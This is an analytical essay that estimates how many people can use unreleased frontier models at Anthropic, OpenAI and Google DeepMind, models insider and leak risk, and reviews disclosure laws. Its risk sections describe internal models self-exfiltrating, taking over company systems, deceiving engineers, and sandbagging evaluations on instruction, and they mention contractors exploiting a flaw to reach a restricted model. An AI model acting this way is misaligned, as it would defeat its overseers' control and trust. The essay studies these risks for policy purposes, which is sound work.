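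No developer or cloud provider appears to have published the size of either group. Perhaps 10 to 50 people at each provider set up and test a model, but this is only a guess. Counting everyone who works in the data centres would give a much higher number, but most of those people would have no practical way to use the model.

Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, and Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude. Anthropic has therefore given employees of a competitor early access to one of its strongest models. Anthropic may trust Google to keep its security team separate from the people who build Gemini, but outsiders have no way to check whether it does.

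### From organisations to people

No Glasswing partner appears to have published how many of its staff use Mythos Preview, so the table below assumes an average of 5 to 100 users per organisation, with 25 as a middle value. The average would be about 5 if partners typically gave the model to a small security team, and about 100 if they typically gave it to large groups of engineers.

| Period | Partner organisations | At 5 users each | At 25 users each | At 100 users each |
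|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before 7 April 2026 | up to 11 | 55 | 275 | 1,100 |
| From 7 April | about 50 | 250 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| After the June expansion, if all qualified | about 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The first row assumes that only the named launch partners had early access. The middle estimate for the last row, 5,000 people, is about the size of Anthropic's workforce in September 2026. If each partner had 100 users, partner staff with access would outnumber Anthropic's employees almost four to one.

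The average could depend on a few very large partners. Suppose that 20 of the 200 organisations have 200 users each and the other 180 have 10 each. The total is 5,800 people, 69% of them at the 20 large partners. An estimate based on a typical partner, with 10 users, would give a total of only 2,000. Figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would therefore improve the estimate more than figures from a hundred small members.

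Spending on the model is a poor guide to how many people use it at partner organisations, as it was inside Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company set aside $100 million in credits for the first partners, with usage priced at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Divided equally among 50 organisations, that is $2 million each, enough for the model to read 80 billion tokens. Either five engineers running agents over a large codebase day and night or 500 engineers asking questions could spend that much.

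Even more people benefit from the model's work. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the programmers who fix those flaws may have read the model's reports. These programmers aren't users, because they can't send the model requests.

Based on the GPT-5 figure, OpenAI seems to use several hundred outside testers per major model. Published testing periods suggest that most testers have access for less than a month, whereas partner access has no such end date. By the summer of 2026, partner staff probably outnumbered testers by at least two to one on any given day, even assuming only five users per partner organisation.

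## How many people have access in total?

On 30 September 2026, between about 3,400 and 49,000 people could probably use at least one of Anthropic's unreleased models. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about partner staff and data workers, because nobody has published how many of them have access on a given day. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are even wider.

The method is the same for each developer. For every group, multiply the number of people (n) by the share who can use at least one unreleased model or version (s), then add the groups:

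N = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃ + n₄s₄

Each group has a low and a high estimate. The low total is the sum of all the low estimates and the high total is the sum of all the high ones, so the true number is unlikely to be close to either end. Someone who can use more than one unreleased model is counted once.

### Anthropic on one day

Anthropic comes first because it has disclosed the most, and the date used is that of its latest headcount, about 5,300. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, repeats the filing's figures of $35 billion in revenue over twelve months and $6.6 million in revenue per employee, which also give about 5,300 employees.

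| Group | Low | High | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,000 | 5,300 | Technical staff only, or everyone |
| Outside testers | 30 | 500 | A few evaluators, or a large red-teaming effort as well |
| Partner staff | 250 | 20,000 | 50 organisations with 5 users each, or 200 with 100 each |
| **Total without data workers** | **3,300** | **25,800** | |
| Data workers | 120 | 23,000 | A tenth of the smallest plausible weekly workforce, or all of the largest |
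| **Total with data workers** | **3,400** | **48,800** | |

Two findings support the high figure for employees. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, and Rai reports that Anthropic uses Claude in its sales and operations teams as well as in research and engineering. But non-technical staff might do all this work with models that are already on sale. The true number could also be below the low figure, since some technical employees may have no use for an unreleased model.

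The low figure for testers is METR's six embedded evaluators plus five people at each of five other organisations. The high figure is the 400 testers OpenAI reported for GPT-5 plus 100 bug-bounty hackers. Either figure could change quickly because outside testing is voluntary for developers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes this arrangement, and one interviewee said of developers that testers "have to stay on their good side".

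The estimate for data workers starts from the 1,200 to 23,000 people who could have handled a typical week's work on Anthropic's feedback platforms in the year to April 2026. Nobody outside the company knows what share of them worked with an unreleased model, so the 10% in the low case is a guess. Both cases assume the volume of work was about the same in September.

A middle case totals 12,800 people, made up of 4,150 employees, 150 testers, 5,000 partner staff (25 at each of 200 organisations) and 3,500 data workers. The data-worker figure assumes three minutes per exchange, 20 hours of work a week and half of the workers using an unreleased model. Employees are about a third of the total. Even without the data workers, they are slightly less than half of the remaining 9,300.

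The count is much smaller for Anthropic's strongest known model, Model 2. No partner or data worker is known to have used it, so its users are some or all of the 5,300 employees and perhaps the METR team.

### The same people by access tier

The 12,800 people in the middle case have very different kinds of access. The next table gives the number of people at each tier. A person with several kinds of access appears in several rows, so the rows can't be added.

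| Access tier | Who has it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate outputs or converse | All four groups | 3,400 | 48,800 |
| Run as an agent | Employees, partner staff, most testers | 3,300 | 25,700 |
| Use with some filters off | Employees with Mythos 5, partner staff, most testers | 600 | 25,700 |
| Use a helpful-only version | Evaluators and some safety researchers | Unknown | A minority of the 3,000 technical staff |
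| Retrain | Some researchers and engineers | Unknown | 3,000 |
| Copy the weights | Some technical staff, some cloud engineers | Unknown | 3,250 |

Partner staff could make "some filters off" one of the largest access tiers. Mythos 5, a less filtered version of Claude Fable 5, is available to partners as well as employees. The low figure assumes that only about 300 employees use Mythos 5.

The last row includes up to 250 people at cloud companies. According to thezvi, the filing lists large contracts with Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and deals to rent chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. If 10 to 50 engineers at each of the five companies can reach the machines that hold the weights, that is 50 to 250 people. The range of 10 to 50 is a guess, and Anthropic may not yet run its models at all five. The 3,000 is an upper limit, because Anthropic probably gives far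 fewer people access to the weights.

### With and without the 50,000 data workers

Anthropic's 50,000 data workers and 5,300 employees can't be added to get a total, because the first figure counts everyone who worked on the platforms over eleven months and the second counts staff on a single day five months later.

A fair comparison counts everyone over the same eleven months. If Anthropic grew steadily, it had about 3,500 employees at the end of April 2026. Allowing for around 200 who had left, about 3,700 people worked there at some point during those months.

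| People with access at any time, May 2025 to April 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2,100 | 3,700 |
| Outside testers | 130 | 1,500 |
| Partner staff | 250 | 5,000 |
| **Total without data workers** | **2,500** | **10,200** |
| Data workers, if all count | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total with data workers** | **52,500** | **60,200** |

If all the data workers count, employees are between 4% and 7% of the total, so the claim that they are under a tenth still holds after the correction. But some data workers may have used only models that were already public, so it is less clear whether all of them should count.

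If about 3,700 data workers, or 7% of the 50,000, used an unreleased model, they would equal Anthropic's entire staff over the period in number, and any more would make employees a minority. For employees to be less than a tenth of the total, at least 54% to 66% of the data workers would have to have used one, depending on how many testers and partner staff there were. That is plausible if most of the feedback was for models still in training, but reaching 7% is much more plausible than reaching 54%.

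### Which unknown matters most

The table below starts from the middle case of 12,800 people and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per partner organisation | 5 to 100 | 8,800 | 27,800 |
| Share of data workers using an unreleased model | 10% to 100% | 10,000 | 16,300 |
| Weekly hours of a data worker | 40 to 10 | 11,100 | 16,300 |
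| Minutes per exchange | 1 to 5 | 10,500 | 15,100 |
| Number of partner organisations | 50 to 200 | 9,100 | 12,800 |
| Share of employees with access | 56% to 100% | 11,700 | 14,000 |
| Outside testers | 30 to 500 | 12,700 | 13,200 |

The total on a single day depends most on the number of users at each partner organisation, which changes it by 19,000 people, about three times as much as the next input. Discussions of internal deployment focus mostly on the share of employees with access, which changes the total by 2,300.

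Over the whole eleven months, though, the count depends more on the share of data workers who used an unreleased model than on the number of users at each partner organisation. Raising that share from 10% to 100% adds 45,000 people, while going from 5 to 100 users at each of the 50 partner organisations of April 2026 adds only 4,750. Anthropic could probably find both numbers in its own records, since it assigns the data workers' tasks and runs or bills for the partners' use.

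### OpenAI

OpenAI has published a good count of testers for one model, but almost no other numbers that can be used in the formula. The figures below are for a day in autumn 2026 when OpenAI had not paused internal use.

| Group | Low | High | Missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 6,600 | Current headcount, and the share with access |
| Outside testers | 30 | 400 | How many test at the same time |
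| **Subtotal from OpenAI's own figures** | **1,000** | **7,000** | |
| Partner staff (Anthropic's range) | 250 | 20,000 | Organisations with early or trusted access, and users at each |
| Data workers (Anthropic's range) | 120 | 23,000 | Any published count |
| **Total** | **1,400** | **50,000** | |

The upper estimate of 6,600 assumes that OpenAI hired as planned. The lower estimate of 1,000 is a guess at how many people would have access in a restricted rollout like the one at the start of Astra's internal use. OpenAI doesn't publish its share of technical staff. Applying Anthropic's 56% to the 6,600 would give 3,700 people with access, a reasonable middle value but no better supported than either end.

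The partner and data-worker rows use Anthropic's numbers only because OpenAI has none. OpenAI could easily fall outside them.

### Google DeepMind

The hardest question in estimating Google DeepMind's total is whether to include engineers elsewhere in Google, who may use versions of its models that are unavailable outside the company.

Delaney and Acharya give the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that is trained on Google's own data and available only inside the company, which encourages its engineers to use it. Strictly, this is an unreleased version of a frontier model, so everyone who uses it belongs in the count. But it may be no more capable than the publicly available Gemini, and training on Google's code doesn't make it more dangerous in the way that a new checkpoint could be.

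| Group | Low | High | Missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's own staff | 2,000 | 8,000 | A worldwide headcount, and the share with access |
| Other Google engineers | 0 | 60,000 | How many use unreleased versions of Gemini |
| Data workers at GlobalLogic | 200 | 2,000 | The share using an unreleased model, and every other vendor |
| Outside testers | No estimate | No estimate | How many people test each model |
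| Partner staff | No estimate | No estimate | Organisations with early access, and users at each |
| **Total of the rows with figures** | **2,200** | **70,000** | |

The range for DeepMind's staff is a guess. The 60,000 is a rough calculation that assumes a third of the employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, were engineers, out of the roughly 183,000 it reported at the end of 2024. One decision about what to count therefore changes the total by a factor of about seven, from 10,000 to 70,000, without any new facts. The calculation is not evidence that 60,000 people at Google have a secret model.

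The table leaves out partner staff because Google's restricted releases come with no list of users from which to estimate their number. Argon, a Google model that thezvi described as still in its evaluation period in autumn 2026, may be one such release.

### Why the three totals can't be added

Adding the three high figures gives about 169,000 people, but this would count many of them more than once, mainly because some data workers serve several developers. If three developers each had 20,000 data workers and the average worker served one and a half developers, their counts would add up to 60,000, but there would be only 40,000 workers.

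Partner employees can also be counted twice. A Google security engineer who uses Mythos Preview, for example, belongs in Anthropic's partner row and perhaps in Google's own count.

People who have permission but never log in also inflate the totals. If a partner gives 100 engineers a login and only 30 ever try the model, it has 30 actual users. If the same share held at every partner, Anthropic's 20,000 would fall to 6,000.

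The gap is probably smaller among Anthropic's employees, but it may not be zero. According to the-geek.ru's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian article about Anthropic's workforce study, 27% of staff in an internal survey said Claude had made them more productive, and another 20% said they increasingly supervised it instead of doing tasks themselves. These answers are about Claude's effects, so they can't be used to count users. Anthropic could find the number itself, because its August 2026 security post describes extending monitoring to most remaining forms of internal agent use on its frontier models.

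### What others have estimated

There appears to be no published estimate of the total for any developer. The closest is Anthropic's own figure of 50,000, which covers only one group. People discussing internal models online sometimes assume the users are "a few thousand employees". That is about right for the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, but it leaves out partner staff and data workers, who make up two thirds of the middle case for Anthropic.

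Researchers have put more effort into estimating how much insiders know than how many insiders there are. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, Buck and Anders estimate that for someone who already follows AI safety closely, working at a frontier company is as useful as about two and a half months of foresight. They think a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between such an outsider and the chief executive, but not all of it, because companies keep some projects separate even from their own staff. This supports counting people by tier, since an employee among the 5,300 may be able to run Model 2 and still know nothing about the next model.

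They also note in their post that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, but that developers now tend to release models soon after finishing and evaluating them. OpenAI's headcount was doubling roughly every 11 months, so it would have grown 1.9-fold over those ten months. If a fixed share of staff had access throughout, nearly half of those with access at the end would have gained it during that time. When models are released sooner, fewer new people get access before release, but a model with no release date, such as Model 2, can keep gaining users for as long as Anthropic runs it.

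## Does risk grow with the number of people who have access?

Risk grows with the number of people who can use an unreleased model, but that number is a poor guide to the risk because the type of access also matters. Fifty people who can copy a model's weights may pose more risk than 50,000 who can only chat with it.

Suppose that each of n people has the same chance, p, of doing serious harm with a model in a given year, for example by attacking a hospital's computers or selling a copy of the weights. The chance that a particular person does no harm is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that nobody does harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one case is:

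1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to a group of 50 people, to Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and to the 50,000 data workers who used its feedback platforms over eleven months. The values of p are illustrative.

| Chance of harm per person per year (p) | 50 people | 5,300 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 41% | 99% |
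| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 5.2% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

When the chance of at least one case a year is small, it is close to n × p, the number of people times each person's yearly chance of causing a case. Doubling the group then roughly doubles the chance. Near 100%, the chance can barely rise, but the expected number of cases still grows with the group. If p is 1 in 10,000, a group of 50,000 would cause five cases a year on average, and a group of 100,000 would cause ten.

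### How large is p?

Nobody has a good estimate of p, even in industries that have worried about insiders for decades. In a 2017 panel transcript from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, the political scientist Scott Sagan recalls that he and Matthew Bunn, who also studies nuclear security, realised they lacked good empirical work on insider threats.

Anthropic searched the conversations of its 50,000 data workers and found no clearly concerning misuse, which gives a rough upper limit on p. If p had been 1 in 10,000 for each worker, about five would have seriously misused the models, and the chance of no cases would have been 0.7%. If the search would have caught every case, p for this group was probably below 1 in 17,000. At that value, the chance of no cases would still be 5%. If the search would have caught only half the cases, the limit rises to about 1 in 8,300.

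That limit covers only biological misuse, by people who mostly didn't know the filters were off. Other kinds of misconduct may be more common. A few contractors used a flaw on the same platforms to reach Mythos Preview. If there were five, that is one deliberate rule-breaker per 10,000 workers, though their misconduct was far less serious than the harm p is meant to measure.

The table also assumes that everyone has access for a whole year, which is wrong for data workers. If 3,500 people working full-time all year had done the same work, the chance of at least one case, at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person, would be about 30%, not 99%. The lower figure is right if the risk builds up with hours of use, but too low if the main danger is someone who takes the job to misuse the model, because that person may need only a few days.

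### People differ, and they don't act independently

Suppose ten of the 5,300 employees each have a 5% chance of doing serious harm in a year, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of at least one case is then 40%, about the same as when everyone's chance was 1 in 10,000, but nearly all of it comes from the ten. Removing their access would lower the overall chance to 0.5%, while removing access for 5,000 of the others would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

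An employer doesn't know who the ten are. If it kept 300 users chosen at random, the chance would fall to about 3%, because most of the ten would probably lose access too. But companies keep the people who most need the model, often senior engineers and researchers, and those people also have the skills to do damage.

Vetting and monitoring can lower p without cutting the number of people with access. If background checks screened out half of the people who would do harm and monitoring stopped 80% of the rest, p would fall to a tenth of its original value. The chance for 5,300 people would drop from 41% to about 5%, the same drop as if nine in ten of them lost access. The assumed effects of screening and monitoring are guesses, and probably too high, since Anthropic's monitors mainly look for misbehaving models and its vendors' screening was weak. Both controls can also weaken as access grows.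 For example, a team that reads 50 sessions a week by hand covers a smaller share of users as the company hires more people.

The results depend most on the assumption that each person's risk is independent. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview all used the same flaw, so one repair would have stopped all of them. Suppose a flaw like that appears in one year out of ten, raising everyone's p to 1 in 1,000 for that year, and that p is zero in the other nine. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but for 50,000 people the yearly chance of at least one case falls from 99% to 10%, with about 50 cases in the bad year. For 5,300 people the chance is also about 10%, with about five cases in the bad year. When one cause puts everyone at risk, a tenfold cut in the group barely changes the chance of an incident, though it does reduce the number of cases.

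People with good intentions can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each person wants the best outcome for everyone and any one of them can take a step that affects all the others. If each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person has to overestimate its value. For example, an employee might publish a model's weights because they believe the public should have them. If 50 people each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to do this, the chance that at least one would is about 40%.

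*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the result depends on people being irrational, because a rational person would take into account that everyone else had the same opportunity and held back. That is a fair point about ideal reasoners, but an engineer who finds a shortcut usually doesn't know how many colleagues have already considered and rejected it. Requiring someone else to agree first gives the engineer that information.

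### A separate sum for each access tier

A Nautilus Institute paper on insider threats to nuclear weapons systems uses the common definition of risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Applied to the access tiers, with h standing for the harm done in one case, this gives:

Expected harm = n₁p₁h₁ + n₂p₂h₂ + n₃p₃h₃ + …

The next table shows an example with three tiers. The values of p and h and the figure of 50 people with access to the weights are invented. One unit of harm is the average damage from one case of misuse by someone who can only converse with the model.

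| What people can do | People (n) | Chance per person per year (p) | Harm per case (h) | Chance of at least one case | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converse | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 5.0 |
| Run as an agent | 5,300 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 10% | 2.1 |
| Copy the weights | 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 |

The 50 people who can copy the weights account for 58% of the expected harm, even though there is only a 0.1% chance that any of them does something seriously wrong in a given year. Withdrawing access from 25 of them would remove twice as much expected harm as withdrawing it from 25,000 of the people who can only chat with the model.

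In general, a small tier poses more risk than a large one if its harm per case is more than (n₁p₁) ÷ (n₂p₂) times as great, where 1 is the large tier and 2 the small one. In the example, this threshold is 5,000. If p were the same for both tiers, it would be 1,000, the ratio of their sizes.

Whether stolen weights could do thousands of times more harm than a misused chat depends on who has them. Delaney and Acharya point out that training a frontier model can cost nearly $1 billion and needs hardware that export controls are meant to keep from US rivals, so a government might find it much easier to steal a finished model. A government could also run thousands of copies. But a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and someone who got real help with a pandemic virus from a chat could do as much damage as any thief. If even one in a thousand cases of chat misuse ended that way, the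 average harm in the large tier would be much higher and the comparison could reverse.

The rules for accessing the weights can matter more than the number of people with access. Suppose two people must collude to steal them, as a strict reading of Anthropic's second-approval rule would require. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and if each person has an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2 million. That estimate is far too optimistic, because a thief needs only a colleague who approves requests without looking closely. If one approver in ten were that careless, the rule would still cut the risk tenfold, which is more than halving the group would achieve.

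None of these sums includes harm that begins with the model itself. An agent can damage systems, evade its limits or deceive an engineer who has done nothing wrong, and that risk depends on how much the agents do, what they can reach and how well people check their work. Delaney and Acharya list ways an untrustworthy internal model could cause harm without a saboteur, including taking over company computers, copying itself to outside servers and passing subtle flaws to its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which a model's only users are other AI systems, so n would be zero. A count of people therefore does not measure this kind of risk. A company could cut its users from 5,000 to 50 and face more of it if the 50 ran more agents with wider permissions.

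### How long can a large group keep a secret?

Wide access also makes it more likely that someone will talk. The best-known attempt to calculate how quickly secrets leak comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that one leak is enough to expose a secret and that leaks happen at random. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance L that it has come out after t years is:

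L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expression for φ is the simple model again, with a leak in place of a harmful act.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated p from the size of the group and the number of years. For the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same value, from 6,700 people and 25 years. The third scandal, over flawed forensic evidence at the FBI, gave a p about 60 times higher than the other two, from 500 people and six years.

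Using the lowest p, Grimes calculated how many people could share a secret with at most a 5% chance of exposure. The limit is about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century.

For 5,300 people over one year, the same formula gives a 2% chance of a leak with the lowest p and 52% with the highest, so the choice of p matters more than the number of people. Because the formula treats the yearly probability φ as a rate, its result can't exceed about 63% in one year, however large the group is. The simple model doesn't have this limit and gives nearly 100% for 50,000 people at the highest p.

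A more serious error affected groups whose size changes. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, the reader nmrqip (2016) noted that some of Grimes's curves rose and then fell, which would mean a secret could come out and later become secret again. This happened because Grimes had put a changing N into a formula that only works when N is constant. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period. He said his conclusions stood because they assumed a group of constant size. He used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

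The correction matters for developers because their workforces grow fast. Anthropic went from about 1,960 employees to 5,300 in a year. At the lowest p, the original formula gives a 2.1% chance of a leak using the final headcount, while the corrected formula gives about 1.4%.

Other problems are harder to fix. Another reader in nmrqip's discussion thread argued that three examples, one of them very different from the others, cannot support a general value of p. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that all three examples are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. He also objects to using the size of an institution as the number of people who knew. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the same calculation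 would give a p 30 times higher.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, separately raised concerns. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

As in Grimes's model, more people and more time both make a leak from an AI developer more likely, but his numbers don't apply. The people who exposed the three scandals he used were revealing wrongdoing, whereas someone who leaks news of an unreleased model may be boasting, helping a journalist or taking what they know to a new employer. Most such leaks do little harm, and many of these secrets need to be kept for only a few months, until the model's release. Leaks of technical methods and weights matter most, but there is no set of past cases from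 which to estimate how often they happen.

### What a smaller group would cost

The formula for harm also gives the chance that at least one person notices a fault. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of spotting and reporting a fault. Fifty users would have a 5% chance of catching it, 3,000 would have 95%, and 5,300 would have 99.5%. The last 2,300 users add less than five percentage points, but each adds nearly as much risk of misuse as the earlier ones. On these assumptions, a company might reasonably stop at 3,000. If each user had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of spotting the fault, 3,000 users would catch it about a quarter of the time, and the extra 2,300 would be more useful.

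Nuclear security experts have debated a similar trade-off. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many people wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued that more guards could mean less security, because an extra guard might be an insider threat, each guard might rely on the others to stay alert, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. Bunn's reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but said it did not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. Safety staff at an AI developer likewise add to the number of possible insider threats, but they are also the people most likely to catch one.

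Tighter access also slows safety work. Researchers who test monitoring or look for hidden goals need the newest model, sometimes in a version that refuses less. When Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026, it removed the risk of another escape during those tests but temporarily lost what outsiders would have found. Delaney and Acharya warn that the strictest security, such as networks with no outside connection, could slow development and deter talented recruits. They also say that security firms with early access could use the months before a release to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

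Risk depends on who has access as well as how many people do. Stix and colleagues describe three possible groups of internal users: the whole company, selected teams, and a few people such as the leadership. They think limiting a model to selected teams could reduce the risk of unchecked use, but could also make it harder to hold those teams accountable. They expect little or no meaningful oversight if only the leadership has access.

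*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting that has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse or expose the plan. Sole access to AI that can plan, hack and design weapons would remove much of that need.

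In April 2025 many employees could use frontier models, including helpful-only versions, but Forethought gave two reasons to expect fewer people to have access in future. First, companies will restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds such as productivity. Second, once AI systems can do AI research, companies may no longer need to give human researchers the newest model. By Grimes's formula, a small group would be hard to catch. With his highest p, a secret shared by ten executives has a 0.2% chance of coming out within a year, compared with 52% for one shared by 5,300 employees.

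Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities among several independent groups rather than giving everyone access. Employees and auditors would be able to use AI that does AI research, and defenders of critical systems would get hacking tools first. Forethought also recommends security that works against a company's own senior executives. Its argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, so it is a stronger argument against narrowing access to future models than to those of 2026.

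Much of the protection Forethought wants comes from employees knowing what a model can do and who is using it, which doesn't require all of them to run it with safeguards off. Anthropic, for example, let its technical staff read the unredacted risk assessment of Mythos Preview. But people who only read reports have to trust whoever ran the tests. Forethought suggests that leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on purpose in evaluations. Employees who used the model every day would have a better chance of noticing that it was much more capable than its test scores indicated.

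## What must developers disclose about who has access?

No rule in the US or the European Union appears to require a developer to report how many people can use its unreleased models. Several laws cover the risks of internal use, but developers mostly report on those risks to regulators in confidence and decide what the reports include. The best numbers so far have come from disclosures under rules written for investors and from companies that published more than they had to.

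### Headcounts for investors

US securities rules known as Regulation S-K require a company that sells shares to the public to describe its workforce, including the number of people it employs, if that matters for understanding the business. Anthropic's registration statement accordingly gives a headcount of about 5,300. The figure covers only employees, and the rule doesn't require companies to disclose which employees can use which models.

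The duty to report headcount applies to the company that issues the shares. Alphabet and Meta therefore report staff for the whole group and needn't say how many work on AI. OpenAI has put off its listing, so it doesn't yet have to publish a headcount. An annual figure also goes out of date quickly at a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026)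 cites the relevant clauses.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The statute, as the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the office to set up a confidential channel for these summaries. A developer that reports a critical safety incident must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

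None of this requires developers to count the people who have access. A California Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could include the number of users in a summary, since it bears on insider risk, but could also comply without it. The public wouldn't see the number either way.

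Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively." It could refer to the number of people, the amount of work or the permissions the model has, and these can differ widely. If 200 engineers run thousands of agents on a model that nobody else can use, one developer might call that extensive use and another might call it a limited trial. A user count wouldn't settle the question, but it would give a regulator a specific figure to use in challenging a developer's description.

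SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise, in its transparency report, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, cites this clause along with matching ones from New York and Illinois. A developer could probably satisfy SB 53's requirement by naming the organisations. That requirement applies only when a model is released, so Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, wouldn't trigger it.

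### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, including annual revenue above $500 million for a large developer. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Like California, New York requires the framework to address internal use, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries every quarter.

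Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026, before New York's final amendments. They found that New York would require developers to register but not to list their internal systems, so the state would know which companies to question without knowing which models to ask about.

The Act also gives a new state office the power to make rules. If that power covers the contents of the quarterly summaries, the office could require developers to report a user count without a new statute, which may be the easiest way to make the count a legal requirement.

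The firmest evidence on Illinois' SB 315 is its clause on outside evaluators, which has the same number as California's, (c)(2)(C). This suggests that the drafters copied California's structure. If they copied the rest too, Illinois would get confidential summaries about internal use but no count of users.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. Kwon and Casper think its provisions suggest that it covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. A coding agent that also maintains the company's ordinary software would probably not be exempt, though a developer could argue otherwise.

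The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act, is more specific. A signatory's model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. In that description, a developer could state that its engineers use the model to write training code without disclosing whether 50 or 3,000 of them do.

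The developer must provide this detailed report when it puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say the main document for a model that stays inside the company is the developer's general safety framework. Developers must still report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life.

| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | What must the developer report about users? | Who sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|
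| US securities rules | No | Number of employees, if material | The public |
| California SB 53 | Yes | At release, how far outside evaluators were involved | The public, but internal-use summaries go to a state office in confidence |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably, if it follows California | As in California | Probably as in California |
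| EU AI Act and code of practice | Mostly, with an exemption for research | How the developer uses the model | Mainly the EU's AI Office |

A US federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and that the bill's enforcement applies only to systems released outside the company.

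Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to the policy specialist Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. For this reason, Kasten asked what the government would learn about internal use under an executive order that introduced a 30-day review period, though he called the period a reasonable compromise.

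### What developers volunteer

Developers have revealed more about users in voluntary reports than in disclosures required by law. For example, Anthropic disclosed its 50,000 data workers in a risk report, though no law appears to have required that number.

Developers will also share internal information with an outsider they trust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used their models internally.

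Developers' own safety frameworks cover internal use in general terms:

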